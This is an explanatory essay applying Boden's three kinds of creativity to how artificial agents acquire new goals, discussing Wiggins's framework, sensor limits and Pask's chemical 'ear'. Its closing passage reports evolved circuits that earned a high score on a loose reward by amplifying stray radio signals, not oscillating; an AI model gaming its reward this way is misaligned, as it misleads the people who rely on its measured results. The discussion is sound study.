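# Combinational, exploratory and transformational novelty in the goals of artificial agents

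## Boden's three kinds of creativity and what they mean for goals

Margaret Boden (1936–2025) was a British cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex who used concepts from artificial intelligence to explain how people come up with new ideas. Her best-known proposal is that they do it in three ways, which she illustrated with poems, paintings, molecules and jokes. In combinational creativity, people put familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar combination. In exploratory creativity, they search an established style of thinking for something they had not yet found in it. In transformational creativity, they change the style so that it allows what it used to rule out.

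The same division applies to goals. Some artificial agents set their own goals, and these can include goals they never had before. How new these goals can be is an open question. An agent may only be exploring or combining goals that its designers' language already allowed, or it may be able to change the space its goals come from, and perhaps even what it pursues for its own sake.

### Combining, exploring, transforming

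In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) used the term "conceptual space" for a culturally accepted style of thinking, such as a theory of chemical molecules, a manner of painting or a national cuisine. A set of rules defines the space, roughly as syntax defines English. Any string of words that obeys the syntax is an English sentence, whether or not anyone has ever said it. The rules of a style are mostly implicit, and art historians can spend a career trying to write them down. Spaces also differ greatly in size. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden contrasted noughts and crosses, where people have long since made every possible move, with chess, where the possible moves are finite but far too many to exhaust.

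Combinational creativity depends on associations more than on the rules of a style. Macbeth, sleepless with guilt, speaks of "Sleep that knits up the ravelled sleeve of care". Sleep and knitting are both dull, familiar ideas, and the line joins them. It works because there are links to find: the knitter is mending a sleeve, and sleep mends a worried mind. Boden insisted on the links. Random pairing is like shaking marbles in a bag, and a program can do it for ever without producing a pair that anyone sees the point of. For that reason Boden thought combination the hardest of the three for computers and the easiest for people, who carry a lifetime of associations around with them. (That judgement predates large language models.)

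In exploratory creativity, a person moves through a space and finds out what its rules allow. The result might be another impressionist painting or another molecule in a known family. Boden compared it to turning off the motorway on a whim and finding a village that is a surprise, even though it was already on the map. Most working artists and scientists spend nearly all their time working this way, and Boden did not mean this as a criticism.

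The BACON family of programs, which Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and others developed from the 1970s, is the computer example most relevant to goals. Given experimental data, the programs rediscovered Boyle's law, Ohm's law and Kepler's third law. But their programmers had primed them to look for mathematical relationships, simplest first. Boden argued that the great achievement of Galileo and his successors was to ask whether mathematics describes physical events at all, and that BACON's programmers had supplied that question. A goal is closer to a question than to an answer, so an agent that gets better at reaching goals may still depend on others to supply them, as BACON did.

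Transformational creativity changes at least one of the rules that define the space. Under the rule that all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms, benzene could not be a ring. Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that it is one, replacing the open string with a closed curve, and this made aromatic chemistry possible. Dropping a rule can also transform the space. Boden's example, in an essay for the philosophy outlet IAI, is cubism, which abandoned the convention of a single viewpoint, so that Picasso could paint a woman in profile with two eyes on the same side of her face. Boden's *Creativity and artificial intelligence* also allows for a third route, adding a dimension that the space lacked.

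According to the IAI essay, such changes tend to start when somebody tests a style and finds that it cannot deliver a result they wanted. A painter's want comes from outside the style and can conflict with it. But if the space being changed is the space of an agent's goals, the origin of the want that would prompt the change also needs explaining.

Boden conceded that there is no sharp border between exploring and transforming, because any rule change, however trivial, permits something that was impossible before. She advised counting superficial tweaks as exploration and judging case by case whether a change is superficial or fundamental. She added that the distinction gets clearer as the space becomes better defined, which is a good reason to start with a small, fully specified example before turning to real agents.

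### New to whom, and worth what

Boden distinguishes two senses of "new". An idea is P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative (H for historical) if, so far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Suppose a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare made the comparison first, but Boden saw no reason to call the girl's remark less imaginative. Psychological novelty is the basic notion, and historical novelty is a special case of it. Boden explicitly applied both to AI systems as well as to people.

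This distinction is independent of the three kinds. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) describes how Gareth Wild set himself the goal of parking in every space of one supermarket's car park. Possibly nobody in history had wanted that before, but parking, parking spaces and the idea of completing a set were all familiar, so the goal looks combinational. Conversely, an agent might transform its goal space and arrive at a goal that every four-year-old already has. The psychological sense is the relevant one here, because the comparison is between what the agent could aim at before and what it can aim at now.

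Boden defines creativity as requiring both novelty and value, and she saw most of the difficulty in value. In her view, it is fairly easy to get a program to change its own rules, but hard to state our values clearly enough for the program to judge the results. With evolved images, a person did the judging. Psychologists and critics can treat novelty and value together. For goals, it is better to separate them and use "combinational", "exploratory" and "transformational novelty" to describe only the change, leaving whether the new goal is good as a separate question.

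### Membership, search and evaluation

Geraint Wiggins, a computer scientist then at Goldsmiths in London, supplied the vocabulary for that separation. Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, pointed out that Boden's "rules" were doing two jobs at once. Some determine what belongs to the space. Others determine how a particular creator gets around in it. Wiggins gave each its own letter and added another for value:

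- **R**, the membership rules, settle what counts as an item of the relevant kind.
- **T**, the search procedure, is the method by which a particular agent moves through the space and reaches some of its members.
- **E**, the evaluation standard, sorts the items worth having from the rest.

Wiggins gives the example of harmonising a chorale tune in the style of Bach, which an expert organist can do at sight but a beginning student struggles to do. Both work under the same rules of harmony (R) but differ in technique (T). An item can therefore lie inside the space and still be out of reach for a given agent. If the student learns a better technique and produces a harmony that used to be beyond them, the space has not changed, although to a listener it may seem just like a change of style.

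E is separate too, because a piece can be a chorale without being a good one. *Creativity and Markov Decision Processes* (2024) restates Wiggins's scheme for reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn more reward. There, too, evaluation plays no part in defining the space, though it does influence how the agent searches. Wiggins also wrote the scheme out formally, and this formal version is the basis for the argument that transformation is only exploration of a larger space.

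Wiggins gave combination no separate letter. He allowed for search procedures that combine several items already found, so combination is part of T, as one way of searching. The room described below shows the consequence.

### What a goal consists of

Recent work on language models uses Boden's three kinds of creativity mostly to classify what a system produces. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) turns them into operations on a problem. Exploratory reasoning changes the candidate solution and keeps the rules, while transformational reasoning changes the assumptions that decide which solutions are admissible. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents built on language models fall short of transformational creativity because they work with predetermined tools, which embody the current conception of the field. It concedes in the same passage that some recent agents make new tools,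 which weakens the argument considerably. *Specific curiosity as a cause and consequence of transformational creativity* deals more directly with goals, modelling a creator who is surprised by an artefact and in response forms an intention to explore part of the design space.

We need a definition of a goal before we can say what would make one new. In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) surveyed agents that generate and pursue their own goals ("autotelic" joins the Greek words for self and end). They start from a psychological definition of a goal as a cognitive representation of a future object that an organism is committed to approach or avoid. For an artificial agent, they turn this into a compact representation of the goal paired with a function that measures progress towards it.

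In a maze, the representation can be a pair of coordinates, and the test checks whether the agent has come within a small distance of them. For goals in words, the test takes a sentence such as "put the cylinder in the drawer" together with the current situation and returns yes or no. *A Song of Ice and Fire* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses about the simplest test possible. Its agent acts in a text-only simulated kitchen. A goal is a phrase, and the agent has reached it when the phrase appears word for word in the description of the kitchen. A phrase for something the kitchen does not yet contain is therefore a goal to make that thing.

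A goal space is the set of goals that an agent can both represent and test for. An agent that could print "make the room symmetrical" but could not tell a symmetrical room from any other would not have that goal. The need for a test is easy to forget with language models, which can print any sentence. The agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), for example, generates its own goal after reading the user's input and before it starts solving anything. Stating a goal is easy for such an agent, but it may not be able to tell when it has succeeded.

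An agent with many possible goals also needs a way to choose among them, and Colas and colleagues describe several. Some agents prefer goals of intermediate difficulty, and some prefer goals in rarely visited parts of the goal space. Others follow learning progress, the recent change in their success at a goal. If an agent's success rate at lifting a red ball has just risen from 20 to 50 per cent, its learning progress is 0.3 and it has a reason to keep practising. A goal that it always or never reaches offers no progress, so the agent has less reason to choose it. One system in the survey multiplies learning progress by the failure rate, to favour goals the agent still often fails to reach. In the example, that gives (1 − 0.5) × 0.3 = 0.15. With the same progress but a success rate of 90 per cent, the result would be only 0.03.

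In Wiggins's terms, R consists of the forms in which an agent can represent goals and the tests that go with them. T is the method by which the agent proposes its next goal. E is whatever decides which proposals it takes up, such as learning progress.

### A room with sixty goals

An agent in a room might state every goal as a verb, a colour and an object. With three verbs (touch, lift, push), four colours (red, blue, green, yellow) and five objects (ball, block, cup, book, chair), it can state 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 goals, from "touch the red ball" to "push the yellow chair". Each verb has a test that works on any coloured object. "Touch" succeeds if the agent's hand makes contact with the object, "lift" if the object leaves the floor, and "push" if the object slides.

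Suppose the agent has tried 25 of the 60 goals. If it tries "lift the green cup" for the first time, that is exploration, because the goal is new to the agent but the rules allowed it from the start.

The agent might also combine two goals by pursuing them at once, say "lift the red ball" and "push the blue chair". There are 60 × 59 ÷ 2 = 1,770 such pairs. A pair can be harder than either goal alone, since holding a ball up while pushing a chair takes a skill that neither goal requires separately. Teodorescu and colleagues list combining known goals as one of the four main ways in which autotelic agents discover new things.

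Suppose the agent wants the layout of the room to be symmetrical. None of its 60 expressions tests for that. In two episodes, the agent could touch, lift and push the same objects but push the red ball half a metre further in the second, leaving the room symmetrical only in the first. All 60 tests would give the same results in both episodes, so any combination of them using "and", "or" and "not" would too. To want symmetry, the agent needs a test that responds to objects' positions relative to one another. That test would be a new primitive, a basic term of the goal language that the agent cannot build from the others, and acquiring it would transform the space.

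The agent may leave the room symmetrical by accident while it is busy with the blue chair. The outcome would be new, but symmetry would not be a new goal, because nothing in the agent registers it as success.

Combination turns out to be less secure as a category of its own. Everything depends on whether the agent's language already contains the word "and":

| Goal language | Goals it can state | "Lift the red ball and push the blue chair" | "Make the room symmetrical" |
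|---|---|---|---|
| Verb, colour, object | 60 | outside the space | outside the space |
| The same, with at most one "and" | 60 + 1,770 = 1,830 | inside | outside |
| The same, joining any number of different goals with "and" | 2⁶⁰ − 1, about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ | inside | outside |

Once the language has "and", each pair is already in the space, so trying one for the first time is exploration. Boden reclassified JAPE, a program that generates punning riddles (a depressed train is a "low-comotive"), in the same way. In 1998 and again in 2009 she treated it as a model of combinational creativity, but in the IAI essay she wrote that it is "really doing exploratory creativity", because it fills in structured joke templates and so explores the possibilities they define. Many agents also explore predefined spaces. Colas and colleagues describe one system whose designers defined goals as logical formulas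 over relations such as being near, on, seeing or holding something. The resulting space is vast, but the designers fixed its limits in advance. Similarly, the space in the last row of the table contains a quintillion goals, but symmetry is not among them.

If the agent starts without "and" and then adds it, this is a transformation under a strict reading of the definition, since a rule has changed and 1,770 goals are newly possible. By Boden's advice on tweaks, it might count as exploration, since every new goal uses only the old tests. Symmetry is a stronger case of transformation because it needs a test the agent did not have. But this classification still depends on the agent's language. If the agent had terms for position and distance from the start, along with "every", it could express symmetry in a long formula, and wanting symmetry would then be exploration.

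People's own goals raise the same difficulty. Davidson and colleagues asked participants to invent single-player games in a simulated child's bedroom full of toys, collected 98 of them, and translated each by hand into a small formal language. The participants reused a few abstract structures heavily. Of the 126 structures found, the five most common made up 47.5 per cent of all occurrences, and 63 appeared only once. All 98 games fit into the one language, with some loss, as the researchers accept. But they chose that language to capture the games, so the fit does not settle whether the participants were exploring a space they already had.

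### Why goals differ from poems and molecules

People judge a poem or a molecule by a standard that comes from outside it. Wiggins observed that chemists assessed Kekulé's ring by asking whether the theory explained the chemical data. The ring met this standard, E, which had nothing to do with strings or rings and stayed the same when Kekulé changed R, the rules about molecular shape.

A goal is a standard for judging outcomes. "Lift the red ball", for example, divides everything that might happen in the room into success and failure. Davidson and colleagues write each goal as a program that takes a record of behaviour and returns a score. An agent that acquires a new goal therefore acquires a new standard, whereas a chemist who makes a new molecule does not.

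The agent therefore judges at two levels, using each goal to judge outcomes and E to judge goals. If it picks its goals by learning progress, it will take up symmetry when practising symmetry brings progress, and drop it once it has mastered the task or stopped improving. The goal is new, but the agent has it for the same reason it had the goal of lifting the ball. Wiggins noticed that a new discovery might change E itself, but left the matter for future work. A theory of where goals come from, unlike a theory of chemistry, has to address this possibility, because E may be the nearest thing the agent has to something it ultimately wants.

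The traditional terms for this distinction are ends, which are pursued for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which are pursued for the sake of something else. If the agent lifts the red ball only because it is blocking the blue chair, lifting it is instrumental, and the agent has no reason to do it once the way is clear. New instrumental goals are easy to generate. Colas and colleagues describe hierarchical systems in which a high-level part of the agent issues sub-goals to a low-level part to maximise some higher-level reward, and every such sub-goal is instrumental by design.

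An agent can gain a new goal without gaining a new end. Suppose the agent has somehow acquired a test for symmetry. If it arranges the room symmetrically because that leaves a clear path for pushing chairs, its goal space has changed but its ends have not. If it keeps arranging the room this way when doing so serves none of its other goals and brings no further learning, there is some case for calling symmetry a new end. The ordinary autotelic agent falls between these cases, since it adopts symmetry as a goal because pursuing it yields learning progress. Whether that makes symmetry an end or only a means to learning progress is disputed. The same question arises about Gareth Wild's car park, since one can always say that he did it for fun.

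There are four views on transformational novelty in the goals of artificial agents. The first is that transforming a goal space is just exploring a larger space, the space of possible sets of rules. The second is that a fixed program or trained model cannot originate a new kind of goal, because its construction already determines every kind it could express. The third is that an agent's goals may be new, but they are not new ends as long as the standard that selects them stays fixed. The fourth is that engineers can build agents that revise their own goal spaces, including their tests.

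## First view: transforming a goal space is exploring a larger one

On the first view, an agent with sixty goals is exploring both when it tries "lift the green cup" for the first time and when it acquires a test for symmetry, though the two seem different in kind. The rules that determine an agent's goals are one set among many possible sets. An agent that changes its rules moves from one set to another, using some method of searching and some standard for judging what it finds, just as it does when moving between goals. The computer scientist Alan Bundy suggested this informally in 1994, and Wiggins formalized it in 2006.

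### From all possible goals to the ones an agent reaches

Wiggins starts with a universe, U, in which every possible concept has its own point, whether it is abstract or concrete, finished or half-finished. U even includes an empty concept, so that a search can start from nothing. The membership rules, R, are statements in a formal language. An interpreter applies them to U and gives every concept a score from 0 to 1, and the concepts that score at least 0.5 make up the conceptual space, C:

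C = {c in U : R gives c a score of at least 0.5}

R therefore only selects goals from U, which is complete from the start. In the example of the room, U contains every goal that anyone could have there, including symmetry, and R selects the 60 that consist of a verb, a colour and an object.

The search procedure, T, takes a list of the concepts found so far and returns a new list, which becomes the input for the next step. T can produce items that R excludes, which Wiggins calls "aberration". The evaluation standard, E, then picks out the valuable items from those T has reached.

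Suppose T works by changing one word in a goal the agent has already tried. "Touch the red ball" then has 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 neighbours, and the agent can reach all 60 goals by moving from neighbour to neighbour. But if T can change only colours and objects, an agent that starts there can reach only the 20 goals that begin with "touch". The other 40 still belong to C, because the agent can represent them and test whether it has achieved them. For example, if somebody told it to lift the red ball, it could tell whether it had done so.

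Wiggins distinguishes two kinds of transformation. Extending T to change verbs is a T-transformation. The agent can then reach 60 goals instead of 20, but C stays the same. Giving the agent a test for symmetry is an R-transformation, which expands C from 60 goals to 61. Boden's transformational creativity corresponds only to R-transformation.

In Wiggins's chorale example, R belongs to a community and T to an individual. But no community has to agree on what a particular agent can aim at, so for a single agent, the distinction between R and T has to depend on whether the agent could recognise success at a goal that somebody else gave it.

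### Searching through rules

The next step in the argument is to treat the rules as the things to search for. R and T are both expressions in a language, which Wiggins calls L. At the meta-level, L takes the place of U, so that the "concepts" are now sets of rules. A further language describes how to get from one set to another, and the same interpreters can serve at both levels. The meta-level has membership rules, a search procedure and an evaluation standard of its own. For the room, they might look like this:

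| | Searching for goals | Searching for rules |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | every possible goal | every set of rules the rule language can express |
| Membership rules | a verb, a colour and an object | every term comes with a working test |
| Search procedure | change one word of a goal already tried | add or remove one term |
| Evaluation standard | the goal offers learning progress | the rules admit a new goal that offers learning progress |

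The agent could add the colour white to the original rules, which would give it 3 × 5 × 5 = 75 goals. It could instead add the verb "turn" and have 80, allow a single "and" and have 1,830, or add the goal "make the room symmetrical" and have 61. Each of these changes is one step at the meta-level, so adding the symmetry goal takes the agent no further from the original rules than adding white does.

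The last row of the table follows Wiggins's suggestion for linking the two levels. He proposed that, at a minimum, a change of rules is worth making if it allows something new that the original E values. If the room contains nothing white, the agent will always fail at the 15 new goals about white objects. It makes no learning progress on them, so it has no reason to keep the new rules. If practice raises its success at symmetry from 0 to 20 per cent, it has a reason to keep them.

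This also weakens Boden's view that transformation is the more profound kind of creativity. Wiggins pointed out that an R-transformation may add only a single, trivial item to the space, while an exploratory search may discover something extremely hard to find.

Wiggins considered merging C with U and doing without transformation, but argued that a valid distinction between exploration and transformation remains. Boden later cited him for the claim that the distinction is empty, which is stronger than anything he defended. In a revised version of the framework, published in Veale and Cardoso's *Computational Creativity* (2019), Wiggins added that a system that reorganises and evaluates itself on several levels is far beyond the scope of traditional AI search.

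It also assumes that the rule language can express a test for symmetry, without which symmetry could not be one step away. The designer may have supplied a catalogue of spare tests that includes symmetry. Or the rule language may have terms for positions and for "every", so that the agent can build the test itself: for every object, there is an object at the mirror-image position. Building it may take several steps. In both cases, everything needed to express the test was available before the search began.

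### When the goal language already covers everything

The framework needs U to be larger than C. If they were equal, an agent could in principle reach everything in U by exploring, and no change to R could add anything to C. Wiggins said in 2006 that this would make transformation unnecessary. In the 2019 version he called it "meaningless" instead, and he tightened an axiom so that C must always be strictly smaller than U.

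This assumption is safe for chorales, because no musical style admits everything, but it is much less safe for goals. Suppose an agent keeps a record of where every object is and writes its tests as programs in a general-purpose programming language. Its goal space then already contains every test that a program can compute from the record, including tests for symmetry and other arrangements of objects. The agent can't make any R-transformations within that range. An agent built on a language model that writes code to check its own success is close to this position.

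Such an agent still cannot aim at everything in Wiggins's U. If its record contains nothing about temperature, directly or indirectly, no program that reads the record can test whether a cup is warm. So "everything" needs a limit. *A closer look at creativity as search* (Graeme Ritchie, 2012) supplies one by placing a set between U and C. This set contains all the possibilities of a given type, such as every array of coloured pixels or every sequence of words, and R selects from it.

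In Ritchie's definitions, a transformation can change R, T and E, but the intermediate set stays the same. In the room, no transformation can bring in symmetry if that set contains only arrangements of the agent's twelve words. But if the set contains every test that a program can compute from the positions of the objects, a change to R can bring in symmetry, provided R did not already admit it.

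Where R already admits the whole set, only T and E can change. Two agents might use the same programming language and the same record of the room. One only proposes things to lift. The other proposes lifting things, then making the room symmetrical, then arranging it so that no two neighbouring objects have the same colour. Their goal spaces are identical, but an onlooker would still call the second agent far more original. On the first view, that originality lies in how the agent searches.

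### Transformation as a change in the odds

Some researchers in computational creativity define transformation this way, as a change in what a search is likely to find. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (Liapis, Martínez and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that designs spaceships for two-dimensional arcade games by alternating between two phases. In the exploration phase, an evolutionary algorithm looks for spaceships that differ as much as possible from those it has already found. In the transformation phase, a neural network learns to compress those spaceships into a short list of numbers that capture how they typically vary. The system then uses these numbers to measure how different two spaceships are, and this new measure guides the next exploration phase.

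The requirements for a valid spaceship never change. It must be in one piece and fill at least half the height and half the width of the image. Liapis and colleagues say the later searches find spaceships that the earlier ones could have found but were very unlikely to. They therefore call the difference between exploration and transformation "quantitative rather than qualitative", and compare what the system does to a painter changing technique.

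In Wiggins's terms, this is mainly T-transformation. But the system also uses the measure of difference to decide which spaceships are interesting, so changing the measure changes part of E. The instruction to find spaceships unlike the previous ones stays fixed.

Luke and Cronin (2026), in *Transformation Is All You Need*, do away with membership rules. In their model, an agent's "topology" gives the probability that the agent will discover each possible item, given what it has discovered so far. Transformation means replacing one topology with another. When the agent gets stuck, it searches possible topologies for a better one, grading each by the value and novelty of the discoveries it has led to. On this account, a benzene ring was always valid for Kekulé, but it was "just too unusual a solution for him to likely see".

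Luke and Cronin treat changes of value separately. They write that an agent that changes its value function is more like someone who used to reject an idea than someone who never thought of it. This distinction is useful for goals. An agent may fail to pursue symmetry because it never proposes it, or because it proposes it and finds it not worth pursuing.

Luke and Cronin accept that transformation is a search at the meta-level, but unlike those who want to abolish the distinction, they think it should be the main subject of their field. They complain that only 37 of 755 papers at the field's main conference between 2010 and 2025 discussed it in any depth. They argue that search at the meta-level is likely to be much slower and probably has a different objective. The room example suggests why it would be slower. The agent has to practise a goal to find out whether that goal is worth practising,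 but it may have to practise many of the goals a set of rules allows to find out whether the rules are worth having. Luke and Cronin also concede that people may need transformation mainly because of their biases and limited working memory, in which case it might be of little use to computers.

A change in the odds describes a change in goals well if the agent could always have proposed symmetry but was very unlikely to. If a new search procedure raises the chance from one in a billion per attempt to one in ten, the expected wait falls from a billion attempts to ten. But the agent with 60 expressions cannot propose symmetry, however the odds among those 60 change. Liapis and colleagues allow for such cases, saying that hard constraints sometimes have to be broken. Kekulé could presumably have drawn a ring at any time, but an artificial agent with a fixed notation may be unable to write the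 goal down, in which case a change that lets it do so makes the goal possible rather than just more likely.

### The same change under different descriptions

Whether a change counts as R- or T-transformation can also depend on how one describes the agent. *Creativity and Markov Decision Processes* shows this with the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities that actions lead from one state to another, and rewards. The agent's policy gives the probability that it will take each action in each state. The paper assumes that the agent can change only its policy. It then lists eleven ways of translating the model into Wiggins's terms and works out three of them.

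In one translation, the concepts are states, and C is the set of all states in the model. The agent cannot change that set, so R-transformation is impossible, and any change of policy is a T-transformation. The paper considers this a weakness, because the translation leaves out the kind of creativity Boden thought was deepest, and suggests that C could instead be the agent's own model of the states, which the agent can revise.

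In another translation, the concepts are transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the state that follows. A transition belongs to C if its probability under the current policy is above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.05, and the agent is standing next to the blue chair. It chooses to push with a probability of 0.04, and a push moves the chair with a probability of 0.9. The transition has a probability of 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036, so it lies outside C. If the agent learns to push half the time, the probability becomes 0.45, and the transition is inside. The same change of policy is now both an R-transformation and a T-transformation. (The third translation, which uses whole sequences of states and actions, has the same result.)

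Researchers can also choose what to place at each level. In an earlier translation, Colin and colleagues treated whole policies as the lower-level concepts. The 2024 paper discusses this option but rejects it, because searching through policies looked more like a meta-level activity.

The definition of a goal space removes some of this freedom for goals. An agent that could already represent and test for "push the blue chair" does not gain a goal by pushing the chair more often. C would still change under the second translation, but only because that translation defines C by what the agent is likely to do.

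### Objections to the reduction

Boden replied to Wiggins in 2009 that exploration alters none of the initial rules of the space, whereas transformation alters some of them. This is true, but Wiggins can agree. An agent that searches through sets of rules changes its rules for stating goals but keeps its rules for conducting the search, so it explores at the meta-level and transforms the level below. Similarly, a parliament that amends a constitution by the constitution's own procedure both follows it and changes it.

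Boden herself gave genetic algorithms as an example of this. They make random changes to other programs and breed from the best results, and she described them as "metarules" that change other rules while staying the same. So the two sides agree about what happens. The reduction proves that changing a goal space takes no faculty beyond search, as long as the rule language can express the new rules. It does not prove that the agent could have had its new goal without the change. The agent in the room could not aim at symmetry until its goal space changed.

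A harder problem for Boden is that, as she admits, there is no clear-cut border between exploration and transformation. Her own examples show this. Karl Sims's image-making program could place one image-generating program inside another, and the results often looked nothing like their predecessors. The sculptor William Latham allowed only small changes, such as altering a number, and his images kept a recognisable style. Boden suggested that if one program did both, the small changes might count as exploring a style and the nesting as transforming it. But both are single changes to an image-generating program, so knowing that a change took place at the meta-level does not tell us how deep it went.

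Ritchie runs into the same difficulty while filling a gap in Wiggins's account. Ritchie points out that Wiggins sorts possible systems at the meta-level into the acceptable, the valuable and the reachable, but doesn't say which of them the creator ends up with, or what makes one system a transformation of another. Ritchie therefore treats the meta-level as a search through complete systems, each with its own R, T and E. A new system is a transformation of the old one if the search can reach it from the old one and the two differ in R.

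Ritchie acknowledged that this is a very low bar, since a difference over one item is enough. The bar is even lower than that because R gives every item a score, so raising one score from 0.70 to 0.71 would count as a transformation even though no item had entered or left the space. Anyone who wants "transformation" to mean a radical change has to add a condition, such as requiring a new primitive.

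Wiggins himself added a different condition. He argued that a creator must be in some sense aware of the rules it is using in order to search through possible rules. If it changes them by a happy accident, he would call the result "serendipitous" rather than transformational. On the least demanding reading, an artificial agent must be able to inspect and edit its rules for stating goals. The reduction would then cover only the changes that an agent makes by searching, and many changes to a goal space would fall outside it. For example, an engineer might install a test for symmetry, or further training might alter a neural network so that it starts to respond to symmetry. Either change would let the agent aim at something new without having explored a space of rules.

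Terence Dartnall (2005), in *Conceptual Spaces and Creative Minds*, questioned whether such rules always exist. Dartnall objected to Boden's comparison with grammar on the grounds that a potter shaping clay or a person drawing a face does not assemble ready-made elements, since the curve of a cheekbone, for example, does not exist before the cheekbone does.

This objection is weaker against Wiggins than against Boden, since Wiggins's R only has to select items, not build them. An agent whose goals are wordless target images still has a goal space if it can tell whether it has matched an image. But the objection applies again at the meta-level, where Wiggins needs rules that the agent can take apart and rewrite. Ritchie avoids the problem by making the language optional and treating R as a function from items to scores. But then "searching through functions" may no longer describe anything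 the agent does. Ritchie left it open whether a real program would contain the two levels or they are only a way of describing it.

### The level at the top

If the agent can also change the rules of its meta-level, by the same reasoning it is exploring at a third level. Wiggins raised this possibility and left it for future work. More levels could be added, but any agent actually built has a last one, where the designer or the training process fixed the rules and nothing in the agent changes them. Rules that rewrite themselves would not avoid this entirely, because something still has to read the rules and carry them out. In Wiggins's scheme, the interpreters that do this stay the same at both levels.

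The first view is right that such an agent, however many of its rules it rewrites, stays within a space it did not choose. How much that matters depends on what the space contains. If the top level offers a catalogue of ten spare tests, the agent can only choose among 2¹⁰ = 1,024 selections from it. The designer could list them all in advance, so it would be fair to say that the designer had supplied every goal the agent could have.

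The designer could not do this if the top level were a general-purpose programming language. An alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10³⁴⁰ strings of 200 characters. Some of them are tests for symmetry, and nearly all the rest are gibberish. The test was "already in the space", but Dartnall complained about this kind of truth when he considered *Hamlet* as a structure in the space of English words. The play belongs to that space, but this doesn't explain what makes it original. Similarly, the size of the programming language doesn't explain how an agent that had only ever lifted and pushed things would arrive at a test for symmetry.

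## Second view: a fixed program or trained model cannot originate a new kind of goal

Supporters of the second view think an artificial agent can never originate some kinds of goal, however well it searches, because whoever built or trained it fixed in advance what it could tell apart. Their arguments draw on the evolution of the senses, the uses of everyday objects and the way language models learn.

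### The first light sensor

Howard Pattee and Peter Cariani, who both worked on the theory of biological systems, based their argument on how senses evolve. Once an animal has a patch of skin that responds to light, mutation and selection can improve the patch until it is an eye. Boden reports that they accept that a program could imitate this improvement, but not the earlier step in which a chance mutation first made a body sensitive to light. Until then, the light around the animal had made no difference to it. A program receives only the types of data its programmer provided for. If these do not include light, simulated evolution will not produce an eye, however long it runs.

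Cariani (1997), in *Emergence of new signal-primitives in neural systems*, distinguished two ways in which new structures and functions arise. In combinatoric emergence, existing elements form new combinations, while in creative emergence, new kinds of element appear. In Cariani's view, computation alone can only recombine the symbols it starts with. A computer can acquire a new primitive only through contact with something that is not made of symbols, such as a person, a physical sensor or an analogue process.

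Cariani (2014), in *The functional organization of self-constructing observer-actors*, applied this to machines that learn. Some adaptation is only steering, or adjusting parameters by small amounts. A machine can also switch, changing which action goes with which perception, while the available perceptions and actions stay the same. Cariani thought that virtually all trainable machines can do no more than this, and that only a machine that builds itself new hardware can create new alternatives.

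Suppose an agent has three sensors that each output yes or no. It can receive 2³ = 8 different readings, and there are 2⁸ = 256 ways of dividing those readings into successes and failures. No program can let it base any other test on a single reading. A fourth sensor raises the number of tests to 2¹⁶ = 65,536, and all but 256 of them use the new sensor. So the limit Pattee and Cariani found is real, but it rises very quickly as sensors are added. With 20 such sensors, far fewer than the number of pixels in a camera, the number of possible tests has over 315,000 digits.

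The limit applies only to goals that depend on something the agent cannot detect. An agent with no information about temperature cannot originate the goal of a warm cup. But if the agent in the room can already see where everything is, it can learn to tell a symmetrical room from an untidy one by processing what it sees in a new way, without a new sensor. Cariani would presumably call that a new combination of existing elements, but it would still be a new primitive in the agent's goal language. The argument leaves open how an agent might acquire goals of this second kind.

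### An ear in a dish

Cariani's example of a machine that did acquire a new primitive dates from the 1950s, when Gordon Pask, a British pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), passed current through platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution. *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines* (Bird and Di Paolo, 2008) explains that threads of iron grew between the electrodes where the current was strongest. A thread conducts better than the solution around it, so it attracts more current and lasts. A thread that carries no current dissolves. Since Pask limited the total current, the threads competed for it.

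One night in 1956 or 1957, Pask and his colleague Stafford Beer tested whether the dish could learn to respond to sound. They trailed a microphone out of a window to pick up the dawn traffic in Baker Street, measured the dish's electrical response and rewarded it with extra current, which let more threads grow. The reward did not specify the threads' shape. Pask announced that the dish was growing an ear. In later experiments, he trained a network of threads to tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one, and grew others that responded to magnetism or acidity.

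The evidence for the first night is weak because it rests on what Beer remembered more than forty years later, and he could not recall exactly how they had rewarded the dish. But even if everything happened as described, the dish gained a new sensor rather than a new goal. Pask, not anything in the dish, chose sound as the thing to detect, and he supplied current when the dish responded to it. The threads then formed a detector that he had not designed.

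### The circuit that became a radio

Boden answered Pattee and Cariani by pointing to an accident in an electronics laboratory. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes experiments in which Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor. Layzell supplied ten transistors but no capacitors. A computer could connect the transistors in different ways by opening and closing electronic switches on a board. The algorithm proposed sets of connections, the computer set up each one and measured the circuit's output, and the best circuits became the parents of the next generation.

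At first, Layzell rewarded only real oscillation and made no progress, because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates. He therefore also gave credit for any strong output, even noise. Ten of the 20 runs then produced oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. But some circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They seemed to be picking up radio signals from PCs in the laboratory and amplifying them. Metal tracks on the printed circuit board served as the aerial. The computer scored each circuit on a two-millisecond sample, and over so short a time the signals were steady enough to pass.

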